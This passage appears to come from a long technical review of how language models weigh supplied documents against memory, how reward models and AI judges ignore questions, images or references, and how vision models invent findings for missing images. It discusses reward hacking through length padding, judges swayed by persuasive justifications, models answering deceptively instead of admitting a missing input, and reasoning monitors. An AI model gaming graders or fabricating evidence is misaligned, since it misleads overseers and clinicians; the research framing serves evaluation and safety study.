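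The swapped passages were also unconvincing. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a passage stating that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly kept their remembered answers when given such text. Xie and colleagues then had ChatGPT write complete, coherent passages supporting false answers. With two such passages and no others, the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4 on a set of questions about people, places and works. The older finding that models keep their remembered answers was therefore partly a result of how researchers had built the conflicts.

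When one passage supported GPT-4's memory and another contradicted it, the ratio rose to 65%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it could also be sensible, because two equally convincing passages cancel out in a weighted sum of evidence, so memory determines the answer.

### Confidence, implausible claims and authority

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested how models respond to documents with errors of different sizes. They wrote 1,294 questions on topics such as drug doses and Olympic records, then altered the answers in the documents, for instance by multiplying a number by a factor from 0.1 to 10. Models followed the document less often the further the false value was from their own answer.

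One question was about the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It changed its answer to 45 mg when a document gave that dose, but kept to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Rejecting the absurd dose therefore did not lead it to the right answer, and it accepted the subtler error, which a doctor would also be more likely to miss.

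Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their remembered answer. For every 10-point rise in the probability a model gave that answer, the rate fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the topic. Lai and Huang's results fit this pattern, since DeepSeek-V3 accepted 92% of the false answers to questions it couldn't answer from memory.

A claim's stated source can also make models more likely to accept it. According to *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), models generally agreed more with a wrong answer as the prompt presented it with more authority, from a hedged suggestion to a claim from a verified source. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such increase. Anyone can write "verified" on a document, so models that respond to the label alone are easy to mislead.

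*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents are least likely to change a model's answer when the fact in question changes over time. This is a problem for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), because what a model learned in training is most likely to be out of date on those facts.

### Ignoring a correct document and accepting a false one

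A test that uses only false documents would give a perfect score to a model that ignores every document. Wu, Wu and Zou therefore measured both errors:

| Model | Followed the document when only memory was right | Kept to memory when only the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (2024) | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

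In this test, models accepted a false document far more often than they ignored a correct one. Which error does more harm in practice depends on how often documents and models' memories are wrong.

Suppose a company's search tool returns a wrong document for 10% of questions and the model's memory is wrong for 30%, with the errors independent. Out of 1,000 questions, both are right on 630, only the document is right on 270, only memory is right on 70, and neither is right on 30. Now suppose another tool searches unreliable websites for well-known facts, so that the document is wrong for 40% of questions and the model's memory for 10%, with the errors still independent. Both are right on 540 questions, only the document on 60, only memory on 360, and neither on 40.

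| Correct answers out of 1,000 | Documents 10% wrong, memory 30% wrong | Documents 40% wrong, memory 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the document | 900 | 600 |
| Always follow memory | 700 | 900 |
| GPT-4o's rates from *ClashEval* | 897 | 712 |
| Claude Opus's rates from *ClashEval* | 914 | 805 |
| Always pick the right source | 970 | 960 |

The two model rows are based on the assumptions that a model is always right when both sources are and that its *ClashEval* rates apply here. Which fixed rule is better depends on the tool. With the first tool, GPT-4o does no better by judging when to reject a document than it would by accepting every document. Claude Opus does better than that rule, but with the second tool it gets 95 fewer questions right than a model that ignored every document.

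### Telling a model which source to use

A developer who knows which source is more reliable can say so in the prompt. Lai and Huang tested several such instructions, including one that told models to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, to base the answer mainly on it, and to decline if it was inadequate. With this instruction, o4-mini gave the passage's false answer on the older events 87.0% of the time, up from 33.9%, and GPT-5.1 did so 74.8% of the time, up from 42.7%. For example, o4-mini could name Joe Biden's December 2020 nominee for health secretary from memory, but under this prompt it gave the passage's false answer, Julian Castro.

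The same prompt also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model declined to answer. On 186 questions, GPT-5.1 accepted the false passage but declined to answer from the true one. The check was unlikely to work well because the true and false passages had the same style and similar lengths, and neither named a source.

On 902 of the newer events, Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that told models to prefer the passage in a conflict, without asking them to check it. All five models tested followed this instruction and gave the false answer about 97% of the time. The opposite instruction, which warned of misleading passages and gave the model's own knowledge priority, also worked. With it, GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of the 552 correct answers it had lost under the checking prompt, and o4-mini recovered 611 of 707. When the passages were true,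 accuracy stayed within a point of its level under the basic prompt. But the warning can't supply knowledge a model lacks, and o4-mini still gave the false answer for 75% of the newer events.

Smaller models follow such instructions less reliably. Li, Chu and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B, in its reasoning mode, to answer only from its own knowledge. When a user or document then contradicted its correct answers, it kept only 56.5% of them, though this was up from 45.3% with a neutral prompt.

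The instruction "answer only from the document" is hard to test with ordinary documents, because a model that answers from memory will often give the same answer as one that uses the document. The test document has to contain a changed fact or leave the question open. If it leaves the question open, a model that follows the instruction should decline to answer. Xie and colleagues gave models a single irrelevant passage with questions the models had already answered from memory. ChatGPT chose "uncertain" 72% of the time, but Llama 2 7B gave an irrelevant answer 92% of the time. Old reports caused a milder form of this distraction in the chest X-ray tests.

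### How instruction tuning can weaken the use of context

Developers turn a language model into an assistant partly through *instruction tuning*, which trains it on example requests and good responses. Many of the requests include a text to work from, so this training should teach the model to use what the user supplies. In *Context-Parametric Inversion* (2024), Goyal, Baek and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B and measured how often it followed the supplied text when that text conflicted with what the model had already learned. The share rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%, while the model's average score on standard benchmarks kept improving. Two other 7-billion-parameter models showed the same rise and fall.

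The researchers attribute the fall to examples in which the text is redundant. A model needs a table of scores to rank the players in it, but a biography of Lionel Messi adds little when the question is which country he plays for. As in the banana example, training adjusts the model more when it finds the right word unlikely. Early in tuning, that word's probability might be 0.1 when the model needs the text and 0.6 when the text is redundant, giving adjustments of 0.9 and 0.4. The examples that need the text have more influence, so the model learns to use it. Later, the adjustments might be 0.05 and 0.2. The redundant examples then have more influence, and the model can reduce their remaining error by relying more on memory.

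Goyal and colleagues proved a version of this for a one-layer network and tested other explanations on Llama 2. Removing training examples that mentioned the countries or capitals in the test did not prevent the fall, and neither did keeping only examples that came with a text. But when they also removed the quarter of examples whose responses were easiest to predict without the text, the fall almost disappeared. This is good evidence that redundant examples were the main cause, at least in that model.

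The habit may also depend on the format of the conversation. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that tuned models lost some ability to use supplied text when the prompt used the chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the model's. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues) reports that training on examples with supplied text makes models rely more on that text and less on memory. The effect of tuning therefore depends on the mix of examples. The recent models that accepted most of Lai and Huang's false passages evidently did not develop a strong general preference for memory.

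A model's memory can override an instruction as well as a document. In one test by Goyal and colleagues, the model is told to write a phrase that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". A model that completes the proverb with "fonder" has ignored the instruction. As tuning continued, Llama 2 made this kind of mistake less often at first and then more often.

Training a model to stick to documents can make it worse at following instructions. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), tuning Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a supplied text made its answers more faithful to the text but lowered its score for following instructions by 37.9%. Shorter answers accounted for part of the drop, but the score still fell considerably when the researchers compared answers of similar length.

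### Information in the middle of a long input

A model may also miss a document or an instruction because of where it appears. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school mathematics problem either at the end of a long input or in the middle. The rest of the input consisted of other problems, with or without worked solutions. Each figure below is the accuracy on 50 problems:

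| Model | Solved problems, 64,000 tokens: end | Middle | Unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens: end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 8% | 98% | 22% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% | 100% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% | 100% | 68% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% | 98% | 78% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% | 100% | 64% |

The last four models are newer, and three of them had no trouble with the solved problems even at the greater length. All four did worse with the unsolved ones. When the problem was in the middle of the input, 76% of the wrong answers from five older models matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. These models may therefore have solved the wrong problem. In the shorter inputs, repeating the problem at the end brought every model's accuracy back to within 4 points of its normal level.

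*Lost in the Middle* by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) is the best-known study of how the position of information affects whether models use it. They gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that passage around. Accuracy was usually highest when it came first or last. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 88.3% with only the right passage and 56.1% with no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the worst position, it did worse than with none. The prompt told it to use only the passages provided, which may have stopped it from answering from memory.

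Later tests found less uniform patterns. *HELMET* (2024) tested models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that they generally did best with information near the end, and often did better with information in the middle than at the start. The effect of position may also be small in real search systems. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work in which it became marginal because misleading passages also appeared in the positions that models favour.

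*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the weakness comes from the structure of transformers, the type of network behind these models, and is present before training starts. It calls the weakness a "structural inevitability" and reports that it remained after the first 100 steps of training. The weakness may be inevitable in a new network, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 showed small differences among solved problems, which suggests that full training can largely overcome it on some inputs.

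## Automated graders that ignore the question or the evidence

Language models also grade other models' answers. A grader should check each answer against the question and any image, document or reference answer supplied with it, but it can ignore any of these inputs, just as a model answering questions can. Developers use the grades to train and compare models, so a grader's mistakes affect both the training and the comparisons.

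The two main kinds of automated grader are reward models and judges. A *reward model* gives each answer a single number, which developers use to steer another model's training or to pick the best of several answers. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers to the same question, with one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected" (*RewardBench 2*, 2025). A *judge* is a language model or VLM that follows written instructions to mark an answer or choose the better of two.

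### How a grader can score the answer alone

Most reward models learn from the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a gap between two scores into a probability:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Training changes the scores to make people's recorded choices more probable. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that different questions in a dataset usually come with different pairs of answers. The network can therefore widen the gap between the two scores in each pair using only the answers. Length is often an easy cue, because people tend to prefer more detailed answers, which are also longer, according to *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*.

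Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 800 of 1,000 pairs. A grader that never reads the question and always scores the longer answer 1.39 points higher agrees with them on 80% of the pairs. Its confidence is also right, since a gap of 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 0.80. Its average training error, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to people's choices, is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Only the other 200 pairs are evidence that people wanted something other than length.

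Now suppose developers train a model against this grader. For each question, the model initially writes a concise answer 80% of the time and a padded one 20% of the time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy is:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(score / β)

If β is 0.5, the gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds of the padded answer by about 16, so its share rises from 20% to 80%. This happens on every question, even where the padding introduces a mistake. Without the penalty, the model could get the highest possible score by giving the same long answer to every question.

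This calculation assumes an extreme grader, and researchers have measured something less specific. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which reward scores correlated strongly with answer length and answers grew longer after training. Those results fit the example, but they do not show that the graders ignored the questions, because some questions need long answers.

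Mao and colleagues built a dataset with the same 80–20 split and trained a small reward model on it. The model quickly learned to prefer longer answers. When they changed the training to prioritize pairs where the preferred answer could not be predicted from the answers alone, the model's average score on a separate benchmark rose from 50.6 to 55.8.

### Splitting the reward in two

To choose those pairs, Mao and colleagues split each reward into two parts:

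reward(question, answer) = answer-only part + question-dependent part

For two answers, they define the answer-only gap as the number d that satisfies:

average over questions of 1 / (1 + e^(−(reward gap − d))) = 1/2

The average gives more weight to questions more likely to have produced those two answers. Subtracting d from the gap leaves a remainder that favours neither answer overall.

For example, suppose answer A explains at length how to boil an egg, and answer B briefly explains how to fry one. A grader scores A 3 points higher than B when the question is about boiling and 1 point higher when it is about frying. If the two questions are equally likely, d is 2, and the question-dependent part is +1 for boiling and −1 for frying. The question moves the gap in the right direction, but the grader still scores A higher when the question is about frying.

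The split depends on the data as well as the grader. If only one question could plausibly have produced a pair, d equals the entire gap, even for a grader that takes the question into account. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that the two parts may not simply add up in every reward model.

A more direct test keeps the answers and changes the question. Mao and colleagues did this on two of the training datasets for QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that did well on common benchmarks. When they substituted random questions, the gaps between the answers' scores stayed centred on their original values. This suggests that the answers themselves largely determined which one scored higher. However, a random question may suit neither answer, leaving no clear right choice. A question that should reverse the ranking, as with the eggs, gives a clearer result.

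The gap between two answers' scores can also stay the same while both scores change. If two answers score 5 and 3 under their own question and 1 and −1 under another, the gap is 2 each time, even though both scores fell by 4 points. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) therefore compared each answer's score under its own question with its scores under four random questions, using five reward models. The score was highest under the right question for 88% to 99% of answers, compared with 20% expected by chance.

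In another test, the researchers replaced every question with the same generic instruction. Across questions, the correlation between the average score graders gave a question's answers and the average human rating of those answers fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. These graders clearly used the question, and some of that use was helpful. But pairwise training rewards only the gap between two answers' scores, so it does not directly teach a grader to score both low when both are irrelevant.

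A grader can also let irrelevant details in the question affect its score. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only a demographic detail in the prompt and kept the answer identical. One widely used reward model gave systematically higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a test that keeps the question the same and rewrites the chosen answer in a different format, length or tone. If the grader's preference flips, it was relying on style.

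Removing the question altogether can be misleading, as Xu and colleagues' tests on mathematics show. They had a model write several solutions to each problem and used a reward model to select one. The figures are average accuracies on four sets of problems:

| What the grader received | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, best of 16 solutions | Llama-3.2-1B, best of 8 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No grader used | 64.4% | 24.8% |
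| Solution and its question | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Solution and a wrong question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is consistent, and that the question matters little. The results in the second column support a weaker conclusion. Removing the question lowered the score by 3 points, and supplying a wrong question eliminated the benefit of using a grader, so this grader did use the question when it had one. A worked solution also tends to repeat the problem's numbers, which would let a grader infer much of a missing question.

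### Text-only shortcuts in multimodal reward models

A reward model that grades answers about a picture can read the question and the answers but neglect the picture. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on three datasets of paired answers about images, then tested each model on new examples from its own dataset and from the other two. Average accuracy was 91.4% on the same dataset and 68.1% on the others. The model trained on POVID, one of the three datasets, scored 100% on its own test set and as low as 47.8% on the others, below the 50% expected from guessing.

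They then removed the images, either only in testing or throughout:

| Reward model | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Trained with images, tested without | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Trained and tested without images | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

The text alone was almost enough to tell chosen answers from rejected ones on each dataset. Length was only part of the reason, since the text-only models still did well when the researchers balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers. POVID's creators made the rejected answers by inserting false details into correct ones, and these details often had nothing to do with the question. A model could therefore learn to reject answers with irrelevant descriptions without checking whether the descriptions were true.

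Li, Wen and colleagues tested whether models trained with images relied on such patterns. They split the unfamiliar test sets into pairs that the text-only models got right and pairs they got wrong. The models trained with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the second group. That suggests the two kinds of model shared a shortcut, but some pairs in that group may have been harder or had doubtful labels, which would also produce a gap.

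Their remedy trains a text-only model alongside the main one and weights each pair by:

weight = text-only error / (text-only error + main model's error)

If the main model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.7 and the text-only model gives it 0.95, the pair's weight is about 0.13. If the text-only model gives it only 0.2, the weight is about 0.82, more than six times as much. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5% on the other datasets and fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%, on the same dataset. The gain on the other datasets is good evidence that the shortcuts had caused part of the original drop.

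The shortcuts also affected which answers the graders selected. Li, Wen and colleagues had a VLM write 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. On MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, the VLM scored 43.4 without selection. Using the ordinary grader trained on RLHF-V to select answers lowered the score to 39.9, while using the reweighted one raised it to 44.5. The ordinary graders still helped in six of the nine combinations of training set and benchmark. The experiments used the graders only to select answers, so it is still an inference that a VLM trained against such a grader would learn to write convincing text without checking the image.

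### Judges that miss contradictions with the image

VLM judges can have a similar weakness without any training on preference pairs. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose between two answers about an image and compared their choices with people's. On one of the two benchmarks, GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.5% of the pairs with the images and 65.5% without them. The images never raised a model's agreement with people by more than about 4 percentage points on either benchmark.

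The judges tended to choose the answer with more explanation and detail. In one example, the question was what a park was called, and the photograph did not show the name. The judge chose an answer with a made-up name, although when given the question directly, the same judge had correctly answered that the name was not visible.

People also preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs, so judges that favoured it usually agreed with them. The reported figures imply that GPT-4o agreed with people on about 85% of those pairs and only 26% of the rest. When Zou and colleagues used equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the judges' accuracy fell to about 55%. This resembles the length example, but length was only part of the cause, since equalising the answers' lengths reduced the gap between GPT-4o's two agreement rates from 59 points to 45.

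Newer judges differ widely. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, had 26 judges mark answers from 1 to 10, then blanked or replaced the question or image. They measured how much of the possible drop in marks occurred, so a fall from 9 to 5 counts as 0.5. A judge that noticed the problem should score close to 1:

| Judge | Wrong question | Wrong image | Blank question | Blank image | Both blank |
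|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

All four judges noticed when the question was wrong, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 mini often gave high marks to answers paired with an unrelated picture, and even when they had neither a question nor a picture. The judges' low scores on blank questions are easier to excuse, because a judge may be able to guess the question from the answer and the image.

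A judge can miss a contradiction because it misperceives the evidence (a perception failure) or because it perceives the evidence correctly but doesn't act on it when grading (an arbitration failure). Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, separated these cases by changing a visual detail in a correct answer and also asking the judge about that detail directly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to rank the correct answer above the altered one in 30.5% of cases. These failures split into 14.0% of all cases where it also got the direct question wrong and 16.4% where it got the question right. The second group looks like arbitration failures, although a correct answer to one question is only a rough sign of what the judge perceived while grading.

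Adding an explanation to a wrong answer can make a grader less likely to reject it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how 14 judges graded the same answers with and without a short justification. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without the justification and 29.7% with it. They also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%, so their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. The justifications made the judges more lenient without clearly improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

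Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same average effect as ordinary justifications. Explanations taken from other questions made the judges stricter, so the judges were reading the explanations, not just reacting to extra text. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when given a justification, but Luna became more lenient on a second dataset.

### Judges that overrule the reference answer

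Many judges receive a reference answer and must decide whether another answer matches it. They can ignore the reference when it conflicts with what they learned in training, much as models ignore documents they are given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones. For each false reference, the judge graded two answers and was supposed to accept the one that agreed with the reference and reject the one that gave the original, true answer.

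A judge that followed the reference would score 100%. One that relied only on its own knowledge, and knew the true answer, would score 0%, and one that rejected both answers would score 50%. These are the results for science questions with a randomly chosen false reference:

| Judge | Original reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
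| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o's score is what one would expect if it rejected both answers, the true one because it disagreed with the reference and the other because it was false. The judges did worst on answers that matched the false reference, which fits this explanation. Llama-3.3-70B scored below 50%, so it must sometimes have accepted the true answer despite the false reference.

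Lee, Hwang and colleagues also tested questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference. When they used the judge's answer as the new reference, the judge graded almost as accurately as with the original. The judges could therefore follow the procedure, and their errors seem to have come from the conflict with their own knowledge. Refusing to endorse a false statement is often sensible, but the same habit would make a judge reject a correct answer when the reference contains a fact that has changed since the judge was trained.

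*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges without a reference answer tend to accept too many wrong answers. It also found that judges given only a reference answer can mark down correct answers that aren't in it.

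## Why explanations and confidence scores do not reveal an ignored input

Researchers can check whether a model or grader ignores an input by changing that input and rerunning the test, but a clinician usually sees a single answer, with an explanation and perhaps a confidence score. The explanation and score can look the same whether or not the image affected the answer.

### Describing images that nobody supplied

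Asadi and colleagues built a test called Phantom-0 to measure how often models produce mirages. It has 200 questions about images but includes no images. The questions cover 20 categories, ranging from chest X-rays to licence plates, with ten questions in each. The researchers sent the questions through the developers' programming interfaces without further instructions. They used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty, and counted any response that did neither as a mirage.

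The frontier models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5 wrote a chest X-ray report in the standard format and concluded that there was no acute abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with textbook features. Someone who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to doubt it.

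The rate depends heavily on the prompt. When the researchers told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Evaluators often include such instructions because the instructions improve accuracy when there is an image. The companies' own chat apps detected missing images more often than the programming interfaces did, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt largely removed this advantage. Software that adds such a line automatically could therefore remove most of this protection when an upload fails.

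### Why a failed upload is dangerous

Ordinary software usually returns an error when a file is missing. A model that produces a mirage instead returns a normal-looking report, and the next person or program to handle it may never have seen the input.

The invented findings can also be alarming. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times each for a diagnosis from a non-existent heart tracing, brain MRI, chest X-ray, tissue slide and photograph of a mole. "Normal" and responses without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment, were more common overall. The wording of the prompt may have contributed, since the model was told there was one attachment and asked for a "final diagnosis". GPT-5's invented normal X-ray could do as much harm by falsely reassuring a doctor whose patient is ill.

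Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation for both the mirages and their content. Ordinary training examples come with the right image, so they don't teach a model what to do when the image is missing or wrong. The model may then answer as if it had the kind of image that usually accompanies the question. For a medical question, that image is likely to show disease, because people tend to collect and share medical images that show something noteworthy. This explanation fits Gemini's answers, but it is a hypothesis about what happens inside the model.

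A wrong image may be harder to notice than a missing one. Ahmed and colleagues gave ten open models questions with a black image, an image of the same general kind from another case, or an image from a different field. The models produced mirages on 45% to 88% of these inputs. An answer did not count as a mirage if it pointed out the problem or described what an unrelated image showed. Two annotators applying this rule disagreed about 46 of 140 cases with an image of the same kind, compared with 13 of 140 with a black image. If a hospital's software sends a model the wrong patient's chest X-ray, the model's report may give no sign of the mistake.

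### What later models do

Newer models vary widely. The table shows results from *Science Edge Evaluation*, which removed the images from 1,116 science questions. The last column counts only responses that mentioned the missing image and gave no concrete answer:

| Model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Declined because the image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
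| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 19.2% | 48.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |

Claude Opus 5 never declined to answer because the image was missing. But the prompt asked for an answer, and a guess counted as an attempt even if the model warned that it had no image. A model that rarely declined may therefore still have noticed the problem.

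The scoring also favours models that guess. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy without images was well below Gemini 4 Argon's, partly because each refusal to answer counted as wrong. It was right on about 38% of the questions it did answer, so it may have declined mainly when the text gave few clues. Developers who optimised for this kind of score would discourage models from declining when an image is missing, which is what a hospital needs them to do.

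Training can encourage models to admit that an image is missing. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI removed important content from some requests while training GPT-5 and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. OpenAI then tested it on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with the images removed. It classified 9% of the responses from GPT-5's reasoning version as deceptive, compared with 87% for its older model o3.

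These results are hard to reconcile with GPT-5's frequent mirages on Phantom-0, but the two tests used different questions, settings and definitions. OpenAI's test also closely resembled the training, so the improvement may not carry over fully to other prompts.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for much less context in health conversations than the earlier GPT-5.2. It lists weaker context-seeking when information may be missing as one of GPT-5.4's main weaknesses. The evaluation did not test missing images, but if a model rarely asks for missing details, the user has to notice what is absent.

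### Two links between the image and the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning shows that the answer is based on the image only if the image affects the reasoning and the reasoning affects the answer. In a mirage, the reasoning may affect the answer even though the image did not affect the reasoning. For example, the model may invent a fracture and then correctly conclude from its own description that the bone is broken.

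Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested the second link in two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on questions about radiology images. They changed one clinical detail in a model's written reasoning, such as the severity of a finding or whether it was present, but kept the image the same. They then made the model continue from the altered text as if the text were its own. Where the change implied a different answer, LLaVA-Med gave that answer 73.5% of the time and MedGemma 61.6%. In a related test, rewording the text without changing its meaning seldom affected the answers.

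So the reasoning did affect the answers, but this is only partly reassuring, because the models usually followed the altered sentence even though the image had not changed. If the original description was correct, a model that checked the image again should have rejected the change. The image probably limited this effect somewhat, because both models followed the text more often when the researchers replaced the image with a plain grey one. The models responded least to changes between left and right, so when an explanation names the wrong side, the answer may not depend on that error.

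The results also depended on how the researchers presented the altered text. When they presented it as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed it only 33.3% of the time and MedGemma 55.9%. In another version, with no instruction to trust the text, LLaVA-Med's rate fell from 34.3% to 16.0% when the same text was labeled as the model's own earlier finding. Showing a model its explanation and asking it to reconsider is therefore a poor test of whether it used that explanation the first time.

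Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) tested the first link in *CheXthought* by asking four models to interpret a chest X-ray without supplying one. The paper states that all four reported disease 100% of the time. But its results table labels that figure a response rate, so it may only mean that the models always answered.

In a second test, the researchers blacked out the part of each X-ray where the disease would be visible. MedGemma 1.5 still reported the disease in 47.4% of cases, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking did so in 19.6%. For pneumothorax, the rates were 75.0% and 41.6%. The models could not have seen the disease itself, but other parts of the X-ray may still have contained clues such as a chest drain, so they weren't necessarily ignoring the image altogether. A version of Qwen3-VL trained on radiologists' spoken reasoning and the places they pointed to reported the disease in only 4% of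 cases.

### Whether explanations mention what changed the answer

An explanation can also leave out the input that determined the answer. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) planted cues in chest X-ray questions and examined the explanations of six models. According to Bhowal and colleagues, the cues included a fake opinion attributed to a radiologist, a leaked answer and a box drawn on the image. If a model copied its answer from the fake opinion, a faithful explanation would mention that opinion.

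The evaluation scored the explanations on three aspects: whether they were clinically sound, whether they identified what had influenced the answer, and whether their tone was appropriately confident. Commercial models scored 25.0% on identifying influences, compared with 1.4% for open models, although some open models matched them in accuracy. The scores for clinical soundness were closer, at 36.1% and 31.7%. Text cues changed the explanations more than visual cues did. Even when an explanation mentioned a cue, the rest of it was not necessarily based on the image, so an explanation that cites a colleague's note may still describe findings the model did not get from the image.

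The researchers checked the automated scoring against the judgments of four radiologists using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. Agreement was 0.670 for crediting influences, 0.387 for clinical soundness and only 0.091 for confidence. The confidence figure was still within the range of agreement among the radiologists, so at least one pair of them must have agreed about as little. An explanation's tone is a poor warning sign if experts can't agree on how confident it sounds.

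Written reasoning can still be useful for monitoring. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.4, automated monitors detected safety-relevant behaviour much better when they had access to the model's reasoning than when they had only its actions or final outputs. But reasoning can also appear to overstate an input's influence. In one test, the model often referred to a planted hint and seemed to use it, but a grader found no effect on the answer. OpenAI thinks the grader probably missed subtle effects, but could not rule out that the model had overstated its use of the hint.

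### Why confidence can stay high

A confidence score is *calibrated* if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A model can be calibrated without using the image. The copier in the earlier example of a thousand patients always gives the note's diagnosis, and the note is right for 800 of them. If the copier reports 80% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated.

A second model could combine the note with the verdict of the image reader from the same example. As before, it would do best to give the note's diagnosis every time, but it can vary its confidence:

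| Note and image reader | Patients | Note is right | Copier's confidence | Confidence of the model using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 650 | 600 (92%) | 80% | 92% |
| Disagree | 350 | 200 (57%) | 80% | 57% |

The two models give identical answers and are both calibrated. A doctor could use the second model's lower confidence to identify the 350 patients to recheck, but couldn't do this with the copier's score. However, a doctor looking at one patient's score can't tell which kind of model produced it. Seeing scores vary across patients wouldn't be enough to tell either, because a model that read only the notes could report more confidence when a note was more detailed.

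A missing image does not have to lower confidence, and a mirage could even raise it. Suppose 60% of the X-rays that usually come with a question show pneumonia, and a model is 95% confident either way when it has the X-ray. With no X-ray, it should average over both possibilities:

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.59

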